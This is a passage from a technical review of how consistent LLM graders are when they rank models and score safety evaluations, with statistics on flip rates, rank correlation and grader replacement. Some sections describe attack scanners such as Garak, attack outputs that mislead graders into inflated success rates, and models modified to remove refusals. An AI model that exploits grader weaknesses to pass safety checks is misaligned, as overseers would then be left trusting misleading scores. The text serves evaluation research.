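Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested the effect of server load by running an open-weight grader on their own server and repeatedly sending it the same 100 requests, each asking for a ranking of ten candidate solutions. When the server was otherwise idle, two passes gave the same complete ranking 98.7% of the time. With eight other streams of requests running, the figure fell to 89.3%, close to the 74% to 88% they measured for four commercial providers. Load can therefore produce about as much instability as commercial services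 show, but the test doesn't prove that load is the cause there. It also doesn't explain why consistency dropped under load, since the server used software meant to make results independent of batch size, or why even the idle server wasn't perfectly consistent.

| Cause | Status |
|---|---|
| Random sampling above temperature zero | Established |
| Batching and rounding | Established as a mechanism, and load had a large effect on one test server; a hypothesis for commercial graders |
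| Expert routing that depends on other requests | Hypothesis for the graders studied here |
| Differences between a provider's machines | Hypothesis |

Gradual changes to the model are unlikely to explain the differences between runs over a few days. Zhu and Zhang sent their 100 requests to one commercial grader five times a day on two days. Two passes on the same day gave identical rankings for a median of 80.5% of requests, compared with 80.0% for two passes on different days. Over five further days, the medians were 81.5% for same-day passes and 81.0% for passes on different days.

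Evaluators also can't use the version information that providers return to detect the noise. DeepSeek reported the same identifier throughout, yet its rankings matched only 88% of the time. OpenAI reported 19 identifiers in one day, but pairs of replies with the same identifier agreed slightly less often than pairs with different identifiers.

### How often verdicts change

In the largest of these experiments, Ayyagari, who works at Google, collected about half a million verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all run at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. Each grader judged the same stored responses from ten models ten times. Arena-Hard (5,000 items) and AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 items) both compare responses with a fixed baseline. On MT-Bench, the graders scored responses from 1 to 10. Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval 2.

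Three of the measures describe individual verdicts.

- The **flip rate** of an item is the share of pairs of runs in which its verdict differs. Ten runs make 45 pairs. The reported rate is the average over all items, and a change from a win to a tie counts as much as a change from a win to a loss.
- The **waver fraction** is the share of items whose verdict changed at least once in the ten runs.
- The **conditional intensity** is the average flip rate of the items that wavered.

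The flip rate is the share of items that wavered multiplied by the conditional intensity. On Arena-Hard, 12.5% of Gemini's items wavered, with a conditional intensity of 39.6%, so two runs disagreed on 4.9% of items. MT-Bench has no wins or losses, so a flip there is a change in which of two models scored higher on a question, or in whether they tied.

| Grader | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate, MT-Bench (first turn) | Conditional intensity, Arena-Hard |
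|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 39.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 39.8% |

Flip rates on the two win/loss benchmarks range from 0.13% to 9.7% across graders, but conditional intensity, the average flip rate among items with split verdicts, hardly differs. Graders therefore differ in how often their verdicts on an item split, not in how evenly they split. If an item's ten verdicts split a to 10 − a, its flip rate is a(10 − a)/45, which is 20% for a single dissenting verdict and 56% for an even split. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 40.7%, close to the observed values. This average depends on the number of runs, and would be 50% for five runs and 36.8% for twenty. The waver fraction,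 the share of items with split verdicts, can rise but not fall as runs are added. Neither conditional intensity nor the waver fraction is therefore comparable between studies that used different numbers of runs.

A pilot study suggests that the flip rate also depends heavily on the task, though Ayyagari treats it as a property of the grader. In the pilot, Haiku compared responses from two related Gemini models on 80 Arena-Hard prompts and flipped on 2.9% of them, about 20 times its rate in the main experiment. The pilot compared the two models directly instead of using the baseline, and it read verdicts from free text instead of a fixed format, either of which could have affected the rate. Reversing the order of the two responses in the pilot left Haiku's flip rate almost unchanged, so a preference for one position is unlikely to explain the flips.

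Caching may also have hidden some of the noise. Some services store the answer to a request and return it when the same request arrives again. Ayyagari did not switch caching off, so the true flip rates could be higher. Haiku's answers can't all have come from a cache, because some of its verdicts changed, but partial caching could explain some of its apparent consistency.

### Why noise in verdicts averages out

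A model's score is an average over hundreds of verdicts, and random changes partly cancel. Suppose each verdict is a win (1) or a loss (0), and the grader returns a win on a particular item with probability p. Two runs disagree if the first gives a win and the second a loss, or the reverse, so the item's flip rate is

f = 2p(1 − p).

The variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), which is f/2. If the noise is independent between items, the variance of an average over N items is the average of these variances divided by N. The standard deviation of a model's score from grader noise is therefore

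√(f / 2N),

where f is now the average flip rate. For Gemini's 4.94% on Arena-Hard, this comes to 0.7 percentage points with 500 items and 2.2 points with 50. Ties make the true value a little smaller, because a change between a win and a tie moves the score by only half a point on that item.

Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, the near-tied pair from AlpacaEval 2, give a rough check on the formula. With a flip rate of 5.29% and 805 items, the standard deviation is 0.57 points for each model's score and 0.81 points for the difference between the two scores. Their 0.3-point gap should therefore reverse in about 36% of runs, close to the observed four in ten.

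The noise in the six-model example is mild by the same formula. With 150 prompts, a standard deviation of 0.5 points corresponds to a flip rate of only 0.75%. A flip rate of 4.94% would raise the standard deviation to 1.3 points, more than enough to make C and D as hard to order as A and B are now.

Independence between items is the assumption most likely to fail. If something about the server made a grader harsher for a whole run, the errors would all lower scores and would not cancel. This would not change the ranking if it affected every model equally.

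### What reruns do to the ranking

With 500 or 805 verdicts per model, all four graders put the same model first in every run. No model that beat the baseline in one run lost to it in another. The order was less stable further down the ranking. Ayyagari measures this with **top-K instability**, the share of pairs of runs in which the set of top K models differs.

| Grader, on Arena-Hard | Mean tau between runs | Top-3 instability | Top-5 instability |
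|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.98 | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.92 | 0% | 53% |

The ranges come from exact ties at the cutoff, where the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. With ten models, a mean tau of 0.96 corresponds to about one reversed pair out of 45, and a mean of 0.90 to two or three. The worst pair of runs had a tau of 0.69, or about seven reversed pairs, even though the grader and all the responses were the same.

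Haiku has the highest tau but one of the least stable top fives. Only about 19 of its 5,000 verdicts ever changed, but it scored the fifth and sixth models almost equally and tied them in three of the ten runs. A few changed verdicts were enough to swap them across the cutoff, like C and D in the six-model example.

Flip rates don't predict the stability of a ranking well. Sonnet 4.6 changed fewer Arena-Hard verdicts between runs than Gemini did, yet its ranking was less stable, probably because it gave neighbouring models more similar scores. Its noise may also have been uneven across the ten models. An evaluator can estimate the noise in the scores from the flip rate, but also needs the gaps between scores to predict how stable the ranking will be.

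A larger set of items should make repeated runs more consistent. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), with 1,000 items per system, is a limited example. Coding agents rebuilt scientific figures as editable slides in two different ways, and the same GPT-5.4 grader scored the results three times. Every statistically significant difference between the two ways had the same sign in all three runs. This is a weaker test of consistency than checking whether a full ranking stays stable, because a difference has to be fairly large to be significant.

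### Grader noise and the choice of prompts

Ayyagari also asked how much of the ranking would stay the same with a different set of prompts. The measure is **adjacent-position separability**, the probability that two neighbouring models keep their order when both the prompts and the verdicts vary. The calculation has three steps.

1. Draw as many prompts as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for both models.
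2. For each drawn prompt, pick one of the ten runs at random and use its verdict.
3. Recompute both scores and check whether the model that ranked higher still leads.

The separability of a pair of models is the share of 20,000 repeated prompt draws in which the higher-ranked model leads. Ayyagari calls two neighbours in the ranking indistinguishable if that share is below 95%. Each draw uses the same prompts for both models. This matters because models tend to do well on the same prompts, so the difference between their scores varies less than the scores themselves.

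One can also hold the prompts fixed and vary only the verdicts, or average the verdicts and vary only the prompts. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in each ranking are indistinguishable.

| Benchmark and grader | Only prompts vary | Only verdicts vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
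| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Grader noise alone makes up to four pairs indistinguishable, but prompt sampling already makes nearly all of them indistinguishable. Adding grader noise to prompt sampling raises the count in only one row, by one pair. A perfectly consistent grader would still leave five to seven of the nine Arena-Hard pairs indistinguishable.

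The size of the two effects explains this. For a model that wins half its comparisons, a single verdict on a randomly chosen prompt has a variance of 0.25. Grader noise at a flip rate of 4.94% accounts for about 0.025 of that, or a tenth, and the rest comes from differences between prompts. (Comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of the prompt variation, so the split for a difference in scores is less lopsided.)

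Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking changes little between runs, with a mean tau of 0.96, but two thirds of its neighbouring pairs of models could plausibly swap order on a new set of prompts. That fraction depends on these ten models and would be lower for a more varied set of models.

### Replacing the grader

Changing the grader disturbed the Arena-Hard ranking much more than running the same one again.

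| Graders compared | Tau, Arena-Hard | Tau, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | not available |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | not available |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | not available |

On Arena-Hard, rerunning Gemini as the grader reverses the order of about one pair of models, while replacing it with Sonnet 4.5 reverses about eight and with Sonnet 4.6 about 13. On AlpacaEval 2, the rankings from Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 are almost the same. A length limit may explain some of the difference between the benchmarks, because it cut off roughly 13% of the responses on Arena-Hard and very few of those on AlpacaEval 2, and graders may differ in how harshly they treat an unfinished response.

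Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that one would expect in advance, for example because a company sells one model as the stronger version of another. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run of every grader that tested them. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked above the older Opus 4.1 in all ten of Gemini's runs, five of Haiku's, and four each of Sonnet 4.5's and Sonnet 4.6's. Gemini always ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, but the three Claude graders never did. Gemini may favour its own responses, but the cut-off responses could also explain the difference. Ayyagari chose the pairs, so eight out of 15 isn't an estimate of the share of published comparisons that would hold across runs and graders.

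### Contradictions within one run

Tau between runs can't show whether the verdicts within a single run contradict one another. A grader that compares models directly might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These three verdicts form a circular triad, and no ranking is consistent with all of them. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) count circular triads to measure consistency within a run, following a method that Kendall and Smith developed for human judges.

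If the grader compares every pair among n models and model i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all groups of three models, and the second counts the groups in which one model beats the other two. The largest possible T is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

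ζ = 1 − T / (largest possible T),

so it is 1 when there are no contradictions and 0 when there are as many as possible.

Suppose the grader's verdicts on A, B and C are circular but all its other verdicts follow the usual order of the six models. A, B and C win four comparisons each, D wins two, E one and F none. Six models form 20 groups of three, and the second term is 19, so there is one circular triad. The maximum is eight, so ζ is 0.875. A, B and C have the same number of wins, so their final order depends only on how the evaluator breaks the tie.

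If a grader tosses a coin for each comparison, its expected ζ is still above 0. On average, a quarter of all groups of three models are circular, which gives an expected ζ of 0.375 for six models and 0.25 for ten. The expected value approaches 0 only for long lists. As with rank-biased overlap, evaluators need the value expected by chance for a list of the same length before they can call a result good.

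A grader can have a high ζ without a high tau between runs, and vice versa. A grader that picked a random order at the start of each run and kept to it would have a ζ of 1 and an average tau of 0. Another might repeat the same contradictory verdicts in every run, which would give a low ζ and a tau of 1.

Pokharel and colleagues found a milder form of this in practice. They had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models compare people who needed housing or emergency medical care and decide whom to prioritise. The Llama model always had the highest ζ, but Qwen had the highest tau between runs. In simulations with a fixed number of candidates, using more comparisons to build each ranking raised tau but left ζ unchanged on average. The extra comparisons averaged out noise in the final order, but each comparison was as likely as before to contradict the others.

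Their result is about people, not AI models, and the coefficient applies only when a grader compares candidates directly. It can't be calculated for Arena-Hard or a typical safety test, where each model gets its own score against a baseline or a rubric. Scores always put the models in a consistent order, even if direct comparisons between them would be circular.

### Orders that rest on a single item

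Zhu and Zhang reported two results that look much worse than Ayyagari's. They set thresholds in advance for the consistency they required before using a grader, and the grader failed twice, scoring 0.400 against a required 0.90 for repeats in the same session and 0.78 against 0.99 for repeats on the next day. These figures are different statistics from different tasks, so they can't be compared as correlations to show that the grader was more consistent after a day than within a few hours. The grader did not rank AI models in either task.

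The 0.400 is a median Spearman correlation for rankings of only four partial solutions. A grader read four partly shown solutions to an arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that each would end in the right answer. Zhu and Zhang ranked the four by these probabilities, repeated the requests and calculated the correlation for each of 31 groups. The estimates changed little between runs, by a median of 0.007. But the two closest estimates in a typical group differed by about 0.0000000003, and some were exactly tied, so tiny changes could reorder the solutions. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little difference between them to rank.

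The threshold was also very strict for such short lists. One swap among four untied items lowers rho to 0.8, so a median of at least 0.90 requires the rankings in more than half of the groups to repeat exactly.

The 0.78 is the share of 100 requests for which the grader put ten candidate solutions in exactly the same order the next day, not a correlation. In half of the 22 rankings that changed, the only difference was one swap of neighbours. The first-placed solution was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order, which corresponds to an average tau of 0.97. The grader can therefore look unstable when judged by exact matches, even though its average tau is close to 1.

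| What the grader's verdicts ordered | Data behind each order | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AI models on Arena-Hard | 500 verdicts per model | Mean tau of 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Four solutions to one problem | One probability estimate per solution | Median rho of 0.40 |
| Ten solutions to one problem | One reply that ranks all ten | Same order in 78% of cases, or a mean tau of 0.97 |

Only the first row measures the stability of a benchmark ranking. The others show how unstable a single item can be, and the second is a particularly unfavourable case because the solutions had nearly identical scores.

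Yagubyan didn't rank models either. The paper defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. If 50 verdicts on a pair of responses split 43 to 7, the flip rate is 14%, but two runs would disagree 25% of the time. Yagubyan's average of 13.6% at temperature 1 would be between 14% and 25% under Ayyagari's definition. The 29 pairs were deliberately close in quality, with average scores above 9 out of 10 for both responses, so a higher rate than on an ordinary benchmark is unsurprising. Yagubyan also randomised which response came first, so the repeats weren't strictly identical, and a preference for one position could have added to the flips.

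According to the paper, noise of this size would change about 14 outcomes on a 100-question benchmark, enough to reverse the order of models up to ten points apart with a "non-trivial probability". This estimate doesn't account for how much the changes cancel out. Even at a flip rate of 25%, the standard deviation is 3.5 points for one model's score and 5 points for the difference between two, so a ten-point lead would reverse in only about 2% of runs and a two-point lead in about a third.

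Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging for the four-solution rankings, with up to 500 samples for each estimate and 748,000 requests in total. The median rho rose only to 0.57, and none of the 500 simulations reached the threshold, because tied solutions can't be ordered consistently, however many samples are averaged. But in a similar simulation for the ten-solution rankings, where most gaps were large enough to resolve, two rankings that each combined five replies were identical 98% of the time, compared with about 80% for single replies.

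## Safety evaluations with noisy or changed graders

Safety evaluations often have fewer prompts than Arena-Hard, count rarer events and compare the result with a limit that a model must meet. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeated several such evaluations or replaced their graders, and most compared verdicts, scores or failure rates. Only one study covered here recomputed a ranking of models and published its Kendall's tau, and that study's benchmarks don't use an LLM grader. For the others, readers have to work out the effect on a ranking from the published scores.

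### Repeating an evaluation with the same grader

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examines aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code calls its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applies its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on a single item near the pass/fail boundary reached about 50%. Tamba also made 690 calls to graders from two providers under several sampling settings. Setting the temperature to zero reduced verdict changes but did not eliminate them. Even when the grader could choose only the most likely token, one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting.

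Tamba compared verdicts and did not rank any models. The seven items were borderline, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary item's verdict changes. The effect of borderline items on a score depends on how many there are and how long the test is. If a test of 50 items includes seven that the grader passes half the time, the standard deviation of the score is √(7 × 0.25)/50, or 2.6 percentage points. With seven such items among 500, it is only 0.26 points.

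Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their 11 graders at temperature zero on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety prompts. For each pair, the grader chose the safer response or called a tie. Up to 5.7% of a grader's votes changed between runs, but win rates changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The table also shows how much win rates changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses.

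| Grader | Votes changed in a rerun | Change in win rate in a rerun | Shift in win rate after swapping the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 0.2 points | 18 points |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 0.6 points | 15 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 0.0 points | 29 points |
| Mistral 8x7b | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 1 point |

The small changes in win rate are about what the √(f/2N) formula predicts. If all 2,303 pairs count towards one win rate and 5.7% of votes flip, the difference in win rate between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant warn that the fluctuation is larger than the gap between many models on leaderboards. That may be true of a 0.6-point change in win rate, but a 5.7% share of changed votes isn't comparable with a gap in scores. They compared votes and win rates but did not recompute a full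 ranking.

Claude 3 Haiku had the same win rates in both runs, to one decimal place, but the largest shift after the swap. An evaluator who only reran it would have missed a 29-point bias. Apologetic wording also has a much larger effect than a rerun, though smaller than the 98% figure suggests, because that figure comes from pairs of responses that were identical except for the apology. In ordinary pairs, adding an apology to all of one model's responses shifted its win rate by up to 15 points.

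Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about repeated scoring in *MTMCS-Bench*, which tests 15 models in three-turn conversations, many of them about an image, where a harmful aim may become clear only gradually. GPT-5-mini scores each conversation from 1 to 5, for safety if the user's aim is harmful and for helpfulness if it is benign. They report that these scores are stable and consistent with human judgments. Even if the scores are stable, the order of the 15 models could still change if some of their averages are close.

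### Repeating the responses

Regenerating the responses adds the tested model's randomness. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a grader labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. Larsen calls this share the flip rate, but it corresponds to Ayyagari's waver fraction.

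For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response had the same label as the majority of all 20 responses for 92.5% of requests. A single response agreed with the majority of five responses at the same temperature for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overestimate agreement with fresh responses, because the single response is one of those used to determine the majority.

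The remaining 7.5% measures disagreement with the majority label, not error in the model's score. If a model complies with a request in four of its 20 responses, the majority label is a refusal, and a single response disagrees with it a fifth of the time. Averaged over many such requests, single responses give the correct compliance rate of 20%, while majority labels give 0%. Majority labels could therefore distort a ranking by compliance rate more than single responses would. Larsen compared labels and did not recompute the model ranking from run to run.

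The same experiment gives a rare measurement of grader noise for individual models, because a model sometimes produced identical responses to the same request. Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature, gave different grades to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The identical responses came from different requests for the two models, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a single flip rate for a whole evaluation can hide an eightfold difference in grader noise between two models.

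### Why a new grader changes rates more than a rerun

The changes in a rerun mostly cancel, but a new grader may be stricter than the old one on nearly every item. Let a be the share of responses that only the old grader counts as unsafe, and b the share that only the new one does. Then

share of changed verdicts = a + b,

change in the unsafe rate = b − a.

In a rerun, about as many verdicts change in one direction as in the other, so the rate hardly moves. If nearly all the changes go in one direction, the rate moves by almost the full share of changed verdicts.

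Larsen had two graders label the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B counted 2,520 responses as refusals that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not, while Claude counted only 203 that Llama 3.1 70B did not. The graders disagreed on 7.8% of responses, and replacing Llama with Claude lowered the refusal rate by 6.6 points, from 87.0% to 80.4%. In the rerun by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, GPT-4 Turbo changed almost as large a share of its votes, but the win rate moved by only 0.5 points.

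The new grader lowered Qwen's refusal rate more than Llama 3.1 8B's. Llama's rate fell from 83.1% to 79.3%, while the published counts imply that Qwen's fell from about 91% to 81.3%. Qwen refused more often under both graders, but its lead shrank from about 8 points to 2. Larsen reports that the order of the models by stability was also the same under both graders. However, only these two models had labels from both graders, and two unrelated rankings of two models would agree half the time.

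In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the graders in Garak, an open-source tool that tries many kinds of attack on a model and reports how often each succeeds. They used Grok 4.1 to regrade the same responses from three models. The old and new verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. Because 82% of Garak's own graders follow fixed rules, such as searching for certain phrases, most of this is not disagreement between LLM graders.

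Erez and colleagues found that estimated success rates could vary by up to ±33%. They compared Grok's verdicts with those of GPT-5.2, which served as a verifier, and used the share of responses on which the two disagreed as the margin on either side of the success rate based on Grok's verdicts. This margin is the largest change that the disagreements could cause. If half of them went in each direction, the success rate would not change. The verifier can also be wrong, although it agreed with one of the paper's authors on 93% of 200 responses.

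Erez and colleagues compared verdicts and success rates but did not rank the three models. The margins for a given attack were similar for all three, which suggests that the errors depend more on the attack than on the model. This would preserve the ranking if the errors also had the same sign, but margins are unsigned, so two models with the same margin could have errors in opposite directions.

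Grader errors may affect some models more than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares graders' verdicts on attacked models with 6,642 human-verified labels and reports that graders often do little better than chance. It attributes this to differences in how the tested models write, distortions that attacks cause in their responses, and ambiguous requests. Many attacks had inflated success rates because their output misled the grader without being harmful. A ranking of attacks by success rate would place these too high, and a ranking of models could penalize one whose style leads to the same mistake. The paper compares only verdicts and success rates, so how much these errors would change a model ranking is unknown.

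### Different settings and no LLM grader

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, recomputed rankings. They tested Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. They varied the prompt wording, sampling settings, number of worked examples and scoring method, giving 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. A script either extracted the answer from the model's text or compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

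They ranked the three models under every combination of settings and averaged tau over all pairs of rankings. The last two columns compare the differences between models with the effect of the settings.

| Benchmark | Combinations of settings | Average tau | Different orders, out of 6 possible | Gap between highest and lowest model average | Range of one model's scores across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
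| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.05 | 5 | 7 points | 32–55 points |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.13 | 5 | 5 points | 35–38 points |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.14 | 4 | 3 points | 37–53 points |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.16 | 6 | 9 points | 39–43 points |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.63 | 3 | 11 points | 6–8 points |

On the first four benchmarks, tau was close to 0, so the ranking under one combination of settings barely predicted the ranking under another. Changing the settings moved a model's score on these benchmarks by several times the gap between the models. CrowS-Pairs is more stable, partly because only one scoring method and one sampling setting apply to it.

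Mixing the two scoring methods accounts for some of the instability. On TruthfulQA, one pair of models appeared in its less common order in 23 of the 48 combinations. With probability-based scoring alone, the order was the same in all 12 combinations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the methods measure different things. They also chose the settings by hand from published practice, so the averages do not describe a random sample of evaluators. Repeating an evaluation with fixed settings would produce less change than this. Still, two laboratories' rankings can have a low tau even when neither used an LLM grader, so it is worth comparing their settings before attributing the disagreement to the grader.

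Changing only the temperature can have a similar effect on a ranking by stability. At temperature 0, the four models that Larsen tested rank, from most to least stable, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. At temperature 1, Gemma 3 is still first but the other three are in reverse order. Three of the six pairs are discordant, so tau is 0.

### The auditor and the grader in SimpleAudit

Gautam and colleagues built SimpleAudit for organizations that must compare models where no labelled safety benchmark exists, such as a Norwegian public agency that needs a model to work in Norwegian. An auditor questions the tested model, and a grader then rates the conversation. Without labels, the researchers could not measure accuracy, so they tested whether the scores respond to a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the tested model, and stabilize over repeated runs.

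The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen 3.5, with 4, 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters. All four could serve as auditor or grader, but never for a tested model larger than themselves. The tested models were the three smaller sizes, each in its normal version and in a version modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse. Every combination ran ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios.

With the two larger sizes as auditor and grader, the estimated probability that a run of the normal version scored higher than a run of the modified one was between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the combination. Safety training clearly affects the scores. But this comparison is easy, like E against F in the six-model example, so it is weak evidence that SimpleAudit can order two normal models of similar safety.

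Gautam and colleagues calculated partial eta-squared to test whether the scores depend mainly on the tested model. For each component, this equals SS/(SS + residual SS), where SS is that component's sum of squares.

| Runs included | Tested model | Auditor | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and modified models | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Modified models only | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Normal models only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
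| Normal and modified models, with GPT-5 added as auditor and grader | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The tested model has the highest value in every row. The auditor's and grader's values are much closer to it in the row for normal models, which most resembles a real choice between products.

None of these values can show whether a new auditor or grader would change the ranking, because the analysis gives each component a separate effect and adds the effects together. In this analysis, a strict auditor lowers every tested model's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. An auditor that is harder on one model than on another can change the ranking, but the analysis counts this difference as part of the residual.

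The scores themselves are better evidence about the auditor. Larger auditors pressed the normal models harder and lowered their scores. With GPT-5 as auditor, the normal models' scores fell into a narrow band. An auditor that is too weak also bunches the scores, but at the high end, because no model fails. In both cases the models nearly tie, and ordinary noise determines their order.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that comparisons between models depend more on the auditor than on the grader. The better graders mostly disagreed by one step of severity. Such a disagreement often shifts every model's score alike, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the grader's effect cancels.

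### What ten runs of SimpleAudit establish

Gautam and colleagues say ten runs are enough because the scores are by then stable to within about one point. They compared the averages of subsets of one to nine runs with the average of all ten. For normal models, the typical deviation on a scenario fell from 8.3 points for one run to 0.9 points for nine.

The deviation shrinks by construction, because the subsets come from the same ten runs as the average they are compared with. Let m₉ be the average of nine runs, m₁₀ the average of all ten and x the score in the run left out. Then

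m₉ − m₁₀ = (m₁₀ − x)/9.

The typical deviation with nine runs is therefore always a ninth of the deviation with one run (8.3/9 ≈ 0.9). The ratio would be the same if the scores were ten times as noisy.

The single-run figure is more informative. If the noise is roughly normal, a typical deviation of 8.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 11 points for one run of one scenario, and 3.5 points for the average of ten runs. Two separate sets of ten runs would typically differ by about 4 points on a scenario. Averaging over scenarios reduces this difference, but not by much with only eight.

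Gautam and colleagues did not report a rank correlation, but a case study in their paper contains enough data to estimate one. They ran Borealis and Gemma 3 models, in four sizes, ten times each on 36 Norwegian scenarios.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Borealis 27B | 43.7 | 5.0 |
| Borealis 12B | 42.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 12B | 35.3 | 4.9 |
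| Borealis 4B | 27.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| Borealis 1B | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 1B | 3.8 | 1.1 |

If the averages are the true scores and the noise is normal and independent, the expected tau is about 0.80 between two single runs and about 0.94 between two sets of ten runs. Borealis 27B would beat Borealis 12B in only 58% of single runs. The scenarios, auditor and grader were the same throughout, so 0.94 applies only to this configuration.

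Changing the scenarios can affect rankings far more. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues scored seven Qwen and Gemma models on four Norwegian and three English sets of scenarios. The rankings by average score in each language have a tau of 0.52, with five of the 21 model pairs in opposite orders. The Qwen models did better in English and the Gemma models in Norwegian. The sets also covered different topics, so language may not be the only cause.

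The order can also depend on how an evaluator summarizes the same verdicts. On the scenarios about language, Borealis 27B's average score was 1.6 points higher than Gemma 27B's, but its share of critical failures was also 3.8 points higher. The published percentages imply eight such scenarios, so 3.8 points is three conversations out of 80, which is too few to say which model really has more critical failures.

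Gautam and colleagues then applied the three tests to Petri, whose grader scores each transcript on 38 dimensions. The "concerning" dimension passed. It separated normal from modified models almost perfectly, and its partial eta-squared was 0.20 for the tested model and at most 0.16 for the auditor or grader. The typical deviation on Petri's ten-point scale again fell to a ninth, from 0.38 with one run to 0.04 with nine.

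Other dimensions failed. For "admirable", the grader had a larger effect on scores than the tested model did (partial eta-squared of 0.26 against 0.20). The dimension for unprompted bizarre behaviour could not separate normal from modified versions of the two larger models better than chance. Only 14 of the 38 dimensions responded to differences in safety or size. Petri can therefore produce usable comparisons, but an evaluator has to choose the dimension before ranking models. The check on Petri compared scores and did not recompute a ranking.

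### Critical misses and the case against rank correlation

A grader can rank models correctly and still miss their worst failures. Gautam and colleagues argue that rank correlation with a trusted grader is therefore the wrong way to choose a grader for safety work. They propose using the critical-miss rate instead. To calculate it, they take the transcripts that the trusted grader, GPT-5, rated critical or high (the two worst ratings) and find the share that the other grader rated low or pass.

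| Grader | Critical-miss rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 44% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B and 122B | about 10% |
| GPT-5, grading the same transcripts again | 4% |

GPT-5 misses 4% of its own severe ratings when it grades a second time, so some of the larger Qwen models' 10% miss rate is probably noise. GPT-5's ratings aren't ground truth, and these rates don't count severe failures that both graders miss.

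The six-model example shows how the argument works. Suppose a grader misses 44% of every model's unsafe responses.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe-response rate | 4.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.4% | 15% | 30% |
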